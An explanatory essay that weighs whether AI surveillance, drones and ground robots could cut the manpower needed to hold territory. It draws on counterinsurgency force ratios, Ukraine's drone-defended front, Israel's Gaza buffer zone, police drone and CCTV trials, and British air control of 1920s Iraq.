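# Whether AI and robots would lower the manpower needed to hold territory

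## What it takes to hold territory

Holding territory means keeping rivals from using an area and getting its residents to comply, over months or years. Armies, police forces and colonial governments have nearly always needed a great many people to do it, because someone has to patrol the streets, question travellers, guard power stations and record who lives where. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots now do parts of this work. Software picks faces and number plates out of camera footage, drones watch roads, and armies are testing ground robots, which are uncrewed land vehicles that a person drives remotely or that partly steer themselves. If machines could do most of the work, a hated government or a foreign army might stay in control with only a small group of loyal people. Whether machines can do that much depends on the daily tasks involved in holding territory.

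Holding territory is a different job from winning a battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross's training course for soldiers, *The Law of Armed Conflict* (2002), distinguishes invasion from occupation. An army that is still fighting over land has invaded it, but occupies it only once it has established its authority there. The occupier then has to keep public order and make sure that someone administers the territory. The US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual, *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* (2006), similarly treats driving armed fighters out of a town as only the beginning. The fighters' recruiters, couriers and safe houses remain, so the group can fill its ranks again.

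A raid seizes an area for a short time and ends with a planned withdrawal, according to the US military definition reproduced in The Lightning Press' *Raid*. Armed drones suit raids very well because they can strike and leave. But residents know that the raiders will leave and that the previous rulers may regain control, so even a successful raid gives residents little reason to change whom they obey.

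Holding territory does not require soldiers everywhere at all times, though. In its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, held that an occupier can keep effective control without troops on the ground if it can make its presence felt "within a reasonable time". The court was considering the Gaza Strip after Israel withdrew its ground troops in 2004 and 2005. Israel still controlled Gaza's borders, the movement of people and goods, import and export taxes, and a buffer zone inside the fence. By the court's reasoning, a force could keep effective control by watching from a distance and going in when needed. However, the court was deciding which legal duties Israel still had, and it tied those duties to the degree of control Israel kept. Holding territory in the full sense requires more, because the holder is trying to prevent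 a rival from governing and building up an armed force, as Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, did in Gaza's interior for most of the years after the withdrawal.

### Three situations that look alike

People often apply evidence about one kind of holding to another. The border between the two Koreas is a line that soldiers hold against an army. South Korea's defence ministry plans to cut the troops at guard posts near the Demilitarized Zone from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and to replace many of them with AI surveillance, as Stars and Stripes (2026), the US military's newspaper, reported. A shortage of young men is a large part of the reason for the plan. The task also suits machines unusually well. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to walk up to the border fence, so once a sensor detects someone, deciding whether that person is a threat takes little further judgement.

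Land that an army has emptied of its residents is similar in this respect. The buffer zone in Gaza is an example: a United Nations inquiry, which the International Court of Justice quoted, described a strip along the fence where Israel had enforced a no-go rule since 2000. In such a place anyone who appears is a suspect. There are no shopkeepers to question and no water bills to collect, and nobody has to be won over or frightened into cooperating. (Emptying the land in the first place is another matter, and forcible transfer of civilians out of occupied territory is illegal.)

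Nearly all of this changes when the population is hostile, meaning that many residents refuse to cooperate and some support or join armed resistance. Residents have every right to be in the street, and a man carrying a bomb looks much like a man carrying a car battery. The force has to find the people involved in the resistance without driving other residents, who may be hiding what they know, to their side. Success with sensors along an empty border is therefore weak evidence that they would work in a hostile city.

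### Twenty per thousand

Planners usually size a force for this third situation by the number of residents, and much less by the number of fighters. They use the force ratio, the number of security personnel per thousand residents, which includes police and local troops as well as foreign ones. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the US research institute RAND, explained in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) that the force has to protect and control the population, and that both jobs grow with the number of people. Even if only a few hundred guerrillas are hiding among a million residents, the force has to guard and check the whole million.

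Quinlivan's historical cases range from about 2 to about 20 security personnel per thousand residents. The United States had about 2.3 police officers per thousand in the early 1990s, and the American constabulary in occupied Germany, where the population had largely stopped resisting, had about the same. India had 5.7 per thousand in Punjab against Sikh militants. Human rights groups accused that campaign of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and it still took about 115,000 people, so brutality had not removed the need for a large force. Britain had around 20 per thousand in Northern Ireland, and about the same in Malaya in 1952. In Malaya, some 71,000 of the roughly 111,000 full-time personnel were police and special constables rather than soldiers.

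Twenty security personnel per thousand residents became the common yardstick. The US Army and Marine Corps manual *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* gave it as the minimum often assumed for effective counterinsurgency. *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), a short history by the Dupuy Institute, an American military research group, reports that Quinlivan had already used the ratio to estimate that Iraq, with 25 million people, would need 500,000 troops. The ratio is disputed, since Quinlivan himself called the 1995 cases suggestive and no fixed ratio fits every conflict, but it gives a sense of scale. A province of one million people would need about 20,000 security personnel, while an ordinary American population of that size would have about 2,300 police officers.

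### What the 20,000 do

Their work falls into five functions. Tal Afar, a city in northern Iraq that US and Iraqi forces took back from insurgents in 2005, provides examples of most of them. *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* describes the operation.

*Presence* means having visible agents among the residents to talk to them, protect them, carry out searches and make arrests. In Tal Afar, soldiers searched house by house, and the Americans and their allies then recruited and trained police from the city and surrounding communities. Presence matters because frightened people keep quiet, and residents who expect insurgents to come at night will not risk being friendly to the government during the day.

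*Intelligence gathering* means finding out who belongs to the resistance, where they are and what they intend. Informants at the Tal Afar checkpoints pointed out insurgents as they came through. Ordinary residents began to volunteer information after the city became safer, so this function partly depends on the one before it.

*Movement control* means deciding who may pass where, through checkpoints, permits, barriers and watched zones. The troops at Tal Afar built an earth bank eight feet high around the whole city, which forced all traffic through the checkpoints. Curfews and travel passes also control movement and require less construction.

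*Guarding* means protecting a fixed site or line against attack or break-in, for instance by posting sentries at a power station. No force can guard everything, so the Army and Marine Corps advise commanders to guard sites that are both vital and likely targets. Their example of a site to leave unguarded is a glass factory, which the economy may need but insurgents may have no interest in attacking.

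*Administration* covers the registers, permits, courts, taxes and public services through which a government deals with residents. In Tal Afar it included restoring water and rubbish collection and paying people for damage. It also includes the census and identity cards, which take more human effort than one might expect. Insurgents may try to get valid cards by registering like everyone else, so the manual suggests requiring each applicant to bring two men from outside the family who swear to the applicant's identity and are held responsible for what they swear.

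One soldier may serve several of these functions within ten minutes. Suppose a patrol of eight walks through a market. People see it, which is presence. A shopkeeper mentions that strangers have rented the house behind the mosque, which is intelligence. The patrol then stops a van and checks the driver's papers, which is movement control. If a camera takes over the checking of vans, the patrol has less to do, but all eight still have to go out to provide presence and gather intelligence. Automating one function can therefore save no manpower, even if the savings look large when that function is considered alone. But once machines have taken over enough of a patrol's tasks, a commander may find that the last one no longer justifies sending eight people.

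### Why one post takes five people

Much of this work has to go on day and night. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 40 of them, one post that must always be staffed takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. Leave, sickness and training raise that to about five. Prisons also have to budget for round-the-clock posts. In a review of its staffing, the Virginia Department of Corrections (2024) cites a 2006 calculation that put the state's average at 5.13 full-time staff for each such security post, which means each officer spent roughly 33 hours a week on post.

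At five people per post, the province's 20,000 could fill 4,000 posts around the clock, or one for every 250 residents. The actual number of posts would be lower, since some of the 20,000 cook, drive, repair trucks or work at headquarters.

Soldiers on operations work much longer weeks. Two of them on twelve-hour shifts can staff a post with no days off, but a foreign army must later bring the unit home to rest and retrain. Quinlivan calculates that an army with a third of its force deployed on six-month tours gives each soldier twelve months between tours. There are then two soldiers at home for each one deployed, so a two-person post requires six soldiers in total. A local police force avoids the rotation, but its officers have families and want weekends off, so it needs about five people per post.

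Machines are attractive because one that could fill a post by itself, without rest, would save around five people, minus the share of a repairer's and a supervisor's time it needs.

### Detect, decide, respond

Few devices can do the whole job of a person at a post. Any security task has three steps: detecting something, deciding what it is, and responding on the spot. At a water pumping station at night, for example, a camera might detect a shape at the fence. Someone then works out whether it is a goat, a teenager or a man with explosives, and someone has to go to the fence to chase off the goat or arrest the man. Administrative work follows the same steps when a clerk spots a doubtful identity card, decides whether it is genuine, and refuses the application or calls the police.

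Cameras can send their pictures to a distant room, where one person can watch many fences and judge the alarms from all of them, but responding takes someone or something close enough to arrive in time and able to do what the situation calls for. Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, writes in War on the Rocks' *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* that a tracked robot cannot climb into a building or process prisoners. He has also watched robots get stuck at a farm gate and go on shooting at targets they had already killed. Better software may fix the last problem, which is a failure of judgement. Taking a prisoner is harder to automate because it requires physical handling as well as judgement, and usually some talking.

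Even when a machine does a step well, the force may not get smaller. The people it replaces may leave the force, so that total headcount falls (*substitution*), or move to other tasks, so that it does not (*displacement*). Watling expects a good deal of displacement. Two people could oversee the firing of a platoon of robot machine guns, but the battalion would then need mechanics for the vehicles, software specialists, and a recovery vehicle with its own crew for robots that sink into soft ground. The Korean plan's fall from 22,000 to 6,000 counts only troops at the guard posts, not the people who will repair the sensors, watch the screens and rush to the fence, so it does not show how much total headcount would fall, if at all.

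A hypothetical site with four round-the-clock posts needs 20 guards. If cameras replace three of the posts, it needs only five guards, but it also needs five people at a monitoring desk, a response team of ten and a repairer. That makes 21 people, one more than before. If ten such sites share the desk and the response team, and each keeps its own guards and repairer, they need 75 people in total instead of 200. Most of the saving comes from sharing, which works only while the team can reach every site in time and nobody attacks two of them on the same night.

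For presence, intelligence gathering, movement control, guarding and administration, the questions are which of the three steps a machine can take and whether using one reduces the total number of people needed.

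## Holding ground against an army with drones and robots

Ukraine's defence against the Russian army in 2025 and 2026 is the best evidence so far that machines let fewer people hold ground. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres, far fewer than NATO planners assumed during the Cold War. If Ukraine held its whole front of about 1,200 kilometres that thinly, it would have only about 1,400 to 2,900 soldiers in forward positions at any one time.

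Even so, Russia has lately gained little ground. Russian troops captured around 260 square kilometres between February and July 2026, barely a fifth of what they took in the same months of 2025, according to a tally by the Black Bird Group, a team of analysts who map the war (cited in Euromaidan Press, 2026).

### How a dozen soldiers can hold several kilometres

Drones and fixed cameras film the land on both sides of the front line. The German broadcaster DW describes a Ukrainian command post in a basement north of Kharkiv, where a battalion commander watches the footage on monitors. When a vehicle or a group of soldiers appears, the defenders can strike it within minutes. They often use an FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small flying bomb that a pilot steers using its camera. Larger drones drop heavier bombs, and artillery fires at targets that reconnaissance drones find. *Emergent Approaches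 to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that Ukrainian units also routinely lay mines along the likely route of an attack while the Russians are still assembling for it.

A large attacking force therefore tends to lose its vehicles before it gets close. Ukrainian infantry spread out in dugouts, tunnels and tree lines so that one strike cannot kill many of them, and they fight the attackers who get through.

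The dangerous strip has become much deeper during the war. A soldier writing in War on the Rocks recalls when the contested zone was only a kilometre or two deep. By May 2026 it reached 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line, according to *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that tracks the fighting daily. The danger is uneven, though. Watling found that most FPV kills in 2025 happened within three kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions, on one side or the other.

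Drones suit all three steps of a security task here. They detect movement from above. Deciding whom to attack is fairly easy because most people moving in the strip are soldiers, so the main question is which side they are on. The drones then respond with explosives, so nobody has to go there to make an arrest.

People still make most of the decisions. In 2025 an experienced drone commander told Watling that pilots with a working video link avoided software that locks onto a target by itself, because the software made most strikes much less effective. Noone (2026) writes in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* that both armies now increasingly use fully autonomous aerial drones. But the front line could be thinly held in 2025 mainly because of cheap aircraft, cameras and remote control, and much less because of AI.

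### What the ground robots do

Soldiers in scattered positions still need water, food, ammunition and batteries, and someone has to evacuate the wounded. Trucks cannot drive into the strip, so supplies are moved from trucks to pickups, then to motorcycles, and finally to soldiers who carry them on foot. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*).

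Ground robots now do much of this hauling. According to Bidochko, they completed more than 100,000 frontline missions between the start of 2026 and 20 August. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives the defence ministry's monthly counts of supply and evacuation missions, which rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August.

Very few ground robot missions involve combat. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the units that uses ground robots most, about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. The Third Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, uses a larger share of its machines in attacks. Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it* quotes an adviser to the corps's commander as saying that 30 percent of its drone fleet takes part in offensive actions. However, that figure counts machines,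 and the share of missions could be lower because a robot that blows itself up makes only one trip.

Supply robots can be worth using even when the enemy destroys most of them. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed the first six robots sent to fetch him, but the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre journey. A rescue team might have lost several people on the same route.

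It is less clear whether this reduces the number of soldiers. Bidochko writes that the robot fleet mainly "absorbs labor", and each robot trip does replace work a soldier would have done. But a soldier who no longer carries water can guard a trench or fly a drone instead, and an army as short of people as Ukraine's will reassign soldiers in this way. The robots therefore displace soldiers into other jobs, which gives Ukraine more defence from the people it has rather than a smaller army.

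Units' published statistics can blur this difference. NC13, the Third Army Corps's unit for armed ground robots, advertises 6,000 lives saved. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that this is the number of people robots replaced on strike missions. For instance, destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and the unit sent two exploding robots instead. A soldier spared ten such missions would seem to count ten times, so the army has not shrunk by 6,000 people, and most of the soldiers replaced would presumably have survived anyway.

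Ukraine's defence ministry wants robots to take over all frontline logistics. The Third Army Corps goes beyond supply and wants them to replace around a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. Meanwhile in Ukraine stresses that this is the ambition of one unusually well-equipped corps, though news reports sometimes present it as national policy. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked industry for 50,000 ground robots in 2026, and the state had contracts for about 25,000 by the middle of the year, as ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026) reports.

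### The robot that held a position for 45 days

The best case for replacing infantry outright comes from NC13. In the summer of 2025 the unit defended a road intersection for 45 days with a single robot, a Droid TW 12.7, which is a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) quotes a corps spokesperson as saying that the robot stopped every attempted breakthrough and that no Ukrainian died. The operator sat about 10 kilometres away, and aimed and fired when drones overhead spotted Russian soldiers.

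The robot was alone at the position, but a crew about 4 kilometres from the line of contact serviced it every two days, according to an interview with Zinkevych in Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026). Each service took four hours at first and two hours after the unit bought spare batteries. Yurii Poritskyi, who runs the company that makes the robot, said in 24 Канал's *Сам проти російської піхоти* (2026) that it came back to reload and then drove out again. With two hours of servicing in every 48, it would have been off duty about 4 percent of the time, plus driving time. Other weapons presumably covered the intersection while it was away.

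The robot also relied on other weapons while in position. According to Poritskyi, Russian infantry threw themselves to the ground when the machine gun opened fire, and FPV drones or a grenade launcher then killed them. So the robot replaced the soldiers in the trench, while an operator, a maintenance crew and the drone pilots worked from somewhere safer.

This account comes mainly from the unit and the manufacturer, which both want more money for robots. Nothing in it is implausible, though, and the job suited the robot. Anyone approaching the intersection was an enemy, so the robot only had to keep them away by shooting. It did not have to search cellars or tell civilians from spies.

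Attacking without soldiers is harder than holding ground without them. In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with no troops, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

### Walking through the gaps

Ukraine was short of soldiers when it had 12 fighters on 5 to 10 kilometres. It did not base that number on how many soldiers its drones could replace, so the number does not show that 12 are enough. Many Ukrainian commanders would gladly have put more infantry in the gaps. Livingstone reports that frontline brigades often have 50 to 60 percent of the people they should have, and some have only 30 percent. In January 2026 the defence minister said roughly 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, and analysts estimated that the army was short of 300,000 people.

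Watling blames Ukraine's recruitment shortfalls for weakening its defences in 2025 enough for Russian soldiers to infiltrate them. In Trench Art's *What Happens When Just 8 Ukrainian Soldiers Defend Half a Mile*, investigators from the Conflict Intelligence Team similarly attribute Russia's slow advance that summer to huge holes in the Ukrainian line and a lack of trained infantry to fill them.

Infiltration is slow, and many soldiers die on the way. Watling describes groups of two to five Russians walking towards Ukrainian positions under sheets that hide their body heat from thermal cameras. Each soldier hangs a radio round the neck and a torch between the legs to see where to step. A command post follows them by drone and directs them by radio to a hiding place, where they may wait for days. Once enough of them have gathered, other troops rush forward on motorcycles and buggies, preferably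 in bad weather, when drones fly poorly. ISW puts the usual group size at one to three soldiers. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian officer* (2026) estimated that drones and other weapons kill 60 to 70 percent of infiltrators before they reach Ukrainian lines, which means that 30 to 40 percent still arrive.

In August 2025 enough Russian infiltrators arrived near Dobropillia, a mining town in the Donetsk region, to open a gap 10 to 15 kilometres deep in the Ukrainian line. Drones had not prevented the breach, and closing it took troops as well as drones. TWZ's *Inside The Fight To Stop Russia's Biggest Battlefield Advance In A Year* recounts that Ukraine rushed in some of its best units, including the Azov corps of the National Guard. Azov and the units attached to it searched and cleared six villages in three days, according to Militarnyi's *Azov National Guard Corps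 Encircles Russian Troops After Breakthrough Near Dobropillya* (2025). Ukrainian troops then cut the infiltrators off from the main Russian force. Clearing the rest still took two and a half months of intense fighting, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine learns hard lessons from Russia's evolving tactics after clearing Dobropillia 'breakthrough'* (2025).

The operation reversed Russia's gains there, but it pulled emergency units from other areas. Rochan Consulting's *Impressions from the field research trip to Ukraine* (2025) reports that Russia took ground in the areas those units had left. It also describes another, less famous case further south, where Russian forces pushed 20 to 25 kilometres into thin Ukrainian lines between July and the autumn. A thin line can work while a strong reserve stands behind it, but the reserve also counts toward the total manpower needed.

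Things have gone much better for Ukraine since then, which is evidence that drones and robots can make up for a lack of soldiers. ISW calculates that Russia advanced by 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, excluding areas it had only infiltrated, against 9.76 in the same months of 2025. Ukraine's infantry shortage was still severe in February, so a sudden supply of new soldiers probably does not explain the slowdown. Better drones were a large part of the reason. Ukraine had also been hunting Russia's best drone pilots and hitting supply roads far behind the front, Russian troops had lost access to the Starlink satellite internet service, and Russia was losing soldiers faster than it recruited them. How well a thin line holds therefore depends on the balance between the two sides' drones and supplies at the time, and that balance has shifted more than once.

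Machines have also begun to do some of the clearing. Noone describes a five-man Russian squad that hid in a few small buildings behind Ukrainian lines, north of Dobropillia. Operators killed all five with three aerial drones and two ground robots, without sending any troops. This weakens the common claim, made at the start of the year in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026), that only infantry can deal with infiltrators. But the Ukrainians already knew which buildings the squad was in, so the case does not show that machines can search a village room by room for hidden soldiers. Reuters reported in September 2026 that ground robots could not yet clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. In the Ukrainian attacks that Watling studied, assault troops cleared the positions with grenades, and fresh infantry then replaced them and dug new positions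 nearby.

An army with good drones can probably hold a front with far fewer infantry than it once needed. It is hard to tell from Ukraine how many fewer, because nobody has seen the same drone defence with full-strength brigades.

### The emptied part of Gaza

Israel also has plenty of drones and sensors, but it holds land in Gaza with a lot of soldiers. The Yellow Line marks the area to which its army pulled back under the ceasefire of October 2025, and the army has since pushed the line forward. Ben Kimon and Halabi (2026), in *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say*, report that Israel held about 64 percent of the strip in October 2026, with two divisions and about 30 outposts. Their newspaper had given about 70 percent two months earlier, so the figure is approximate. Few civilians remain on the Israeli side of the line.

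This area would need almost no troops by the usual yardstick of 20 security personnel per thousand residents, because almost nobody lives here. But a full-strength division usually has 10,000 soldiers or more, so even at half strength the two divisions would put about 10,000 soldiers on some 230 square kilometres. By the same yardstick, that would be enough for a hostile city of half a million people.

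Emptying the land has moved the people whom Israel fears to the other side of a line that the army has to guard. *'Hamas is still working. They are entrenching themselves'* (Green Shaulov, 2026) reports from a guard post 150 metres from crowded tents and a busy market. The outposts stand roughly a kilometre and a half apart. In front of them, the army tries to keep a strip one to two kilometres wide free of people so that anyone who enters it stands out, much as in the Ukrainian drone belt. Soldiers also drill every day to look for tunnels, which drones cannot detect from the air.

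Some of this work is temporary. Troops blowing up tunnels and buildings may leave when they finish, so the two divisions are not the minimum needed to hold an empty area. Geography also makes Gaza harder to hold with few troops. Ukraine can let attackers advance a few kilometres while drones attack them. The Israeli battalion that Green Shaulov visited was two kilometres from both Gaza City and the nearest Israeli homes, so attackers who made even a small breakthrough could reach civilians on foot within half an hour.

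Before October 2023, Israel's doctrine rested on intelligence and superior technology, with troops defending the border and entering Gaza when necessary. Hamas broke through that month. Since then the army has added about 30 battalions and some 40,000 reservists and extended compulsory service to 32 months. These troops serve on several fronts, including Lebanon and Syria, and Israel may have overcorrected after the attack. Still, an army with some of the world's best surveillance decided it needed more people to hold ground, even where hardly anyone lives.

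### Denying ground and governing people

Ukraine's drone belt and Israel's empty strip both deny ground, which means they stop an enemy from using it. The defender can treat nearly all movement there as hostile. A force that governs a city cannot do this, because attacking everyone who moved would be a crime against civilians and would soon stop the city from functioning.

The difference already causes trouble behind the Ukrainian front. Rochan Consulting reports that Russian special forces often cross rear areas in civilian clothes and put their uniforms back on later. A drone can film such a man clearly and still give the operator no reason to stop him. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide for themselves whom to kill, because children and elderly people still live where the army fights. The population there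 mostly supports the army. In a hostile city, many residents would help the man in civilian clothes, or at least not report him.

The evidence from Ukraine is mainly about guarding, one of the five functions, where machines clearly let fewer soldiers cover a line. It also covers the crudest kind of movement control, which is stopping everyone from passing. Drones gather a great deal of intelligence about where soldiers are, but very little about which residents belong to a resistance. Neither Ukraine nor Gaza shows whether machines can reduce the manpower needed for presence and administration. Ukrainian police and local councils patrol markets, settle disputes and issue identity cards behind the front, so drone units don't have to, and hardly anyone is left to govern in the part of Gaza that Israel holds.

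## Presence among the population

The best evidence on presence comes from ordinary policing and from governments that tried to control territory with aircraft. Cameras and robots can remind people that they are being watched, and drones often reach an incident before a patrol car. Machines are much worse at protecting residents who have cooperated with the authorities, or at bringing someone out of a house alive when he refuses to leave.

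### Watching and turning up

Police foot patrols can reduce crime. Ratcliffe et al. tested this in Philadelphia in the summer of 2009, using more than 200 officers in a randomised trial across 60 places with a lot of violent crime. Violence fell significantly where the officers patrolled. Replacing them with cameras would save money if cameras had the same effect.

Installing cameras alone made no significant difference to most measures of crime in Newark, New Jersey, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime-prevention programmes. Two operators had to watch 146 cameras, and in a typical week the system led to less than one arrest or stop. The operators told researchers that they often did not report what they saw because the suspects would be gone by the time a police car arrived.

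Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol*, tried to fix both problems at once. They sorted 38 camera sites into 19 pairs with similar crime levels and randomly chose one from each pair. An extra operator watched only the chosen sites and could radio two patrol cars that had no other duties. The operator and patrols worked from 8 pm to midnight, four nights a week, for 11 weeks in 2011.

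During those hours, calls to the police about violence fell by 48 percent relative to the other sites, and calls about disorder fell by 49 percent. Calls about drugs did not fall, although three quarters of what the operators reported involved drugs.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because the incident counts are small. Violent incidents at the chosen sites fell from 40 in the same hours of the previous year to 25, while they rose from 21 to 34 at the others. In the 11 weeks after the trial, Piza and colleagues found no significant reduction in violence or disorder. Still, the trial separates the effect of police response from that of police visibility, which usually increase together. The patrol cars were unmarked, so residents did not see more police on the street, but officers now responded to what the operators reported. The operators' 74 reports led to 64 arrests, checks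 or questionings.

This took more people than before, since the police added an operator and two cars. But if each car carried two officers and a supervisor went along, about six people covered 19 sites, where posting an officer at each would have taken 19. Software could probably do much of the operator's watching, because the operator's main limit was attention, but the cars would still need crews.

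### Robots at the crossing

China is trying out robots where a traffic officer would stand. SUPCON, a technology firm in Hangzhou, has put 15 of them on the city's streets since May 2026, according to *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The robot is 1.88 metres tall, rolls on wheels and swings its arms in time with the traffic lights. When its cameras detect a rider without a helmet or a car over the stop line, it gives a spoken warning.

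SUPCON counts more than 170,000 warnings so far, or about ten an hour for each robot. Few officers would have the patience to keep up that rate for eleven hours a day. The company also says that helmetless riding and stop-line violations have fallen by more than 40 percent. Reuters could not verify these figures, but they are plausible.

China's robot traffic police cannot make anyone stop, and enforcement remains the job of human officers (Popa, 2026, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes an evening rush hour when the deputy head of the local traffic squadron directed one side of a crossing and a robot directed the other. The robot may have replaced a second officer, but one officer was still working there.

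Legged robots are starting to do similar work. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) describes one that worked at the race on 1 November. The robot can patrol preset routes, warn people and answer their questions. Its manufacturer describes its job as giving repetitive roadside advice.

A cyclist has reasons to obey a robot that tells people to wear helmets. Helmets are a good idea, and the police could find and fine anyone who ignores the rule. The robot's authority comes from officers who are not there, so it lasts only as long as residents believe that those officers would come.

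### Drones that arrive before the police

American police increasingly send a drone to an emergency call before, or instead of, a patrol car. A pilot listens to the emergency line and can launch it while the caller is still talking. By February 2026, more than 1,000 US public safety agencies had the federal waivers required for such programmes, according to EFF, a digital rights group, though many have yet to start flying.

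The best figures come from a randomised trial of drones as first responders, which the criminologist Scott Mourtgos ran in Montgomery County, Maryland, from December 2025 to April 2026. According to early results in the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*, the drones flew to 652 calls and took a median of 4.6 minutes to arrive, against 12.3 for patrol officers. In 19.5 percent of the flights, or about 127 calls, the pilot decided that nobody needed to go in person, which averages less than one call a day.

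The share is very similar in Chula Vista, California, which started the first programme of this kind in 2018. Patrol officers there did not need to respond on 4,629 of just over 25,000 missions, or about 18.5 percent (Chula Vista Police Department, 2026). The drone manufacturer Skydio reports 41 percent for Lakewood, Colorado, but a company advertising its drones will naturally pick a customer with good numbers.

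Police can often close a call because the drone shows that no action is needed. In 2019, people in Chula Vista reported a man waving a gun, but the drone pilot saw him use the object to light a cigarette. Officers still had to handle the calls that did need action, including the 4,138 arrests in which the department says a drone played a role.

The saving is also small in absolute terms. Drones spared Chula Vista's patrols 4,629 responses over more than seven years, or fewer than two a day. More drones could raise that figure, especially if they handled lower-priority calls. San Francisco's police planned to test this in the summer of 2026. Under the design registered in *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026), pilots would flip a coin to decide whether a drone handled such a call.

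In a presentation against buying such drones for Berkeley, California, CLJC argues that neither other cities' data nor peer-reviewed research supports the claimed staffing benefits. This is a fair objection to the older tallies, because a department that counts its cancelled patrols cannot tell how much work they would have involved. The Maryland trial is better evidence. Response times there improved even for calls without a drone, which suggests patrols had more time to spare. But Mourtgos still treats the effect on officers' workload as an open question.

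The drones also need staff. Montgomery County has had to station someone on a rooftop to keep each drone in sight, although automatic launch pods could remove that job. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for American police departments, describes a trial in Miami Beach in which a drone launches by itself and flies to an officer who needs backup. The guide lists staff shortages as a major reason for starting a programme. Short-staffed departments will send the officers that drones free up to other calls, so the drones shift officers to other work without reducing their number.

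### From a compliant city to a hostile one

Residents give all these police forces a great deal of unpaid help by detecting and reporting crimes. Someone in Chula Vista who hears a break-in, for example, calls the police. Many residents of a hostile city would not call, and some would call to lure a patrol into an ambush. A drone can help guard against an ambush by checking the scene before the patrol arrives, but it cannot replace honest calls from residents.

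A force could instead keep drones overhead all day and wait for trouble to appear. Montgomery County and Chula Vista have promised not to do this, but an occupier or a police state need not make that promise. Its drones would detect far more fights and roadside bombs than an American department's do, but they would still miss a threat that someone makes quietly in a kitchen.

Newark's police were also trying to deter different people from those an occupying force would face. Most of the violence and disorder in Newark probably came from people acting on their own, who could go home. Drug dealing was the most organised of the three problems and the only one that did not fall during the trial. Piza and colleagues suggest that this may be because a dealer is unlikely to be arrested on any given day. Insurgents are more like drug dealers than like people acting on their own, so Newark's success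 with street violence probably overstates what the same method would achieve against a resistance movement.

Protecting people who cooperate is harder still. Suppose a shopkeeper has told the occupying army about a bomb workshop, and three masked men come to the door at night. A drone might arrive in 97 seconds, the average in Chula Vista when the drone gets there before the patrol. It could film the men and broadcast warnings through a loudspeaker. If armed, it could also fire, but it might hit the shopkeeper's family a few metres away. If it doesn't fire, the shopkeeper has to survive until someone comes. A gun turret outside the shop would react faster, but it would reveal to the neighbours that the shopkeeper had informed.

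Placing cameras on every corner avoids singling anyone out. The cameras can also record where attackers came from and where they went, which gives the army a better chance of catching them the next day. This could deter some attacks, and it is the most promising way for machines to help. But the deterrent depends on the army catching people regularly, and a shopkeeper who doubts that it will do so will not talk.

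Machines could do some of the work of talking to residents. Foreign soldiers often need an interpreter for even simple exchanges, whereas an AI system can converse in the local language and take complaints by phone at any hour. Talking through a drone is more awkward. CJTTEC notes that some police drones carry speakers for one-way announcements, but that a two-way conversation requires the drone to land or hover low. Language is also only part of the difficulty, because residents who ask for protection want someone who can promise it and who will still be seen in the neighbourhood next month.

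### Ruling Iraq from the air

A century ago, Britain tried to hold a whole country with few troops on the ground. In 1920 it had over 60,000 British and Indian soldiers in Mesopotamia, now Iraq, where some three million people lived. That matched the later yardstick of 20 soldiers per thousand residents. They still could not contain a revolt that summer, and Britain had to send 19 more battalions. More than a thousand of its soldiers were killed or went missing.

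The British government wanted a cheaper way to hold Iraq, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) offered one. From October 1922 an air marshal commanded all British forces there, with eight squadrons as the main garrison. When a tribe refused to pay taxes or raided its neighbours, aircraft could threaten its villages and then bomb them until its leaders gave in. In a passage reproduced by Global Policy Forum, Hugh Trenchard, the head of the RAF, expected the tribes to submit quickly if they had "nothing to fight against on the ground". Aircraft gave them far fewer chances to kill soldiers and steal rifles than infantry patrols did.

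Air control helped cut British military spending in Iraq from roughly £23 million in 1921–22 to under £8 million a year later. It was not the only reason for the fall, since the revolt was over and the army had begun to leave before the RAF took charge. Still, Britain never had to bring back a garrison of 60,000 during the 1920s, and it used air control to put down several smaller rebellions.

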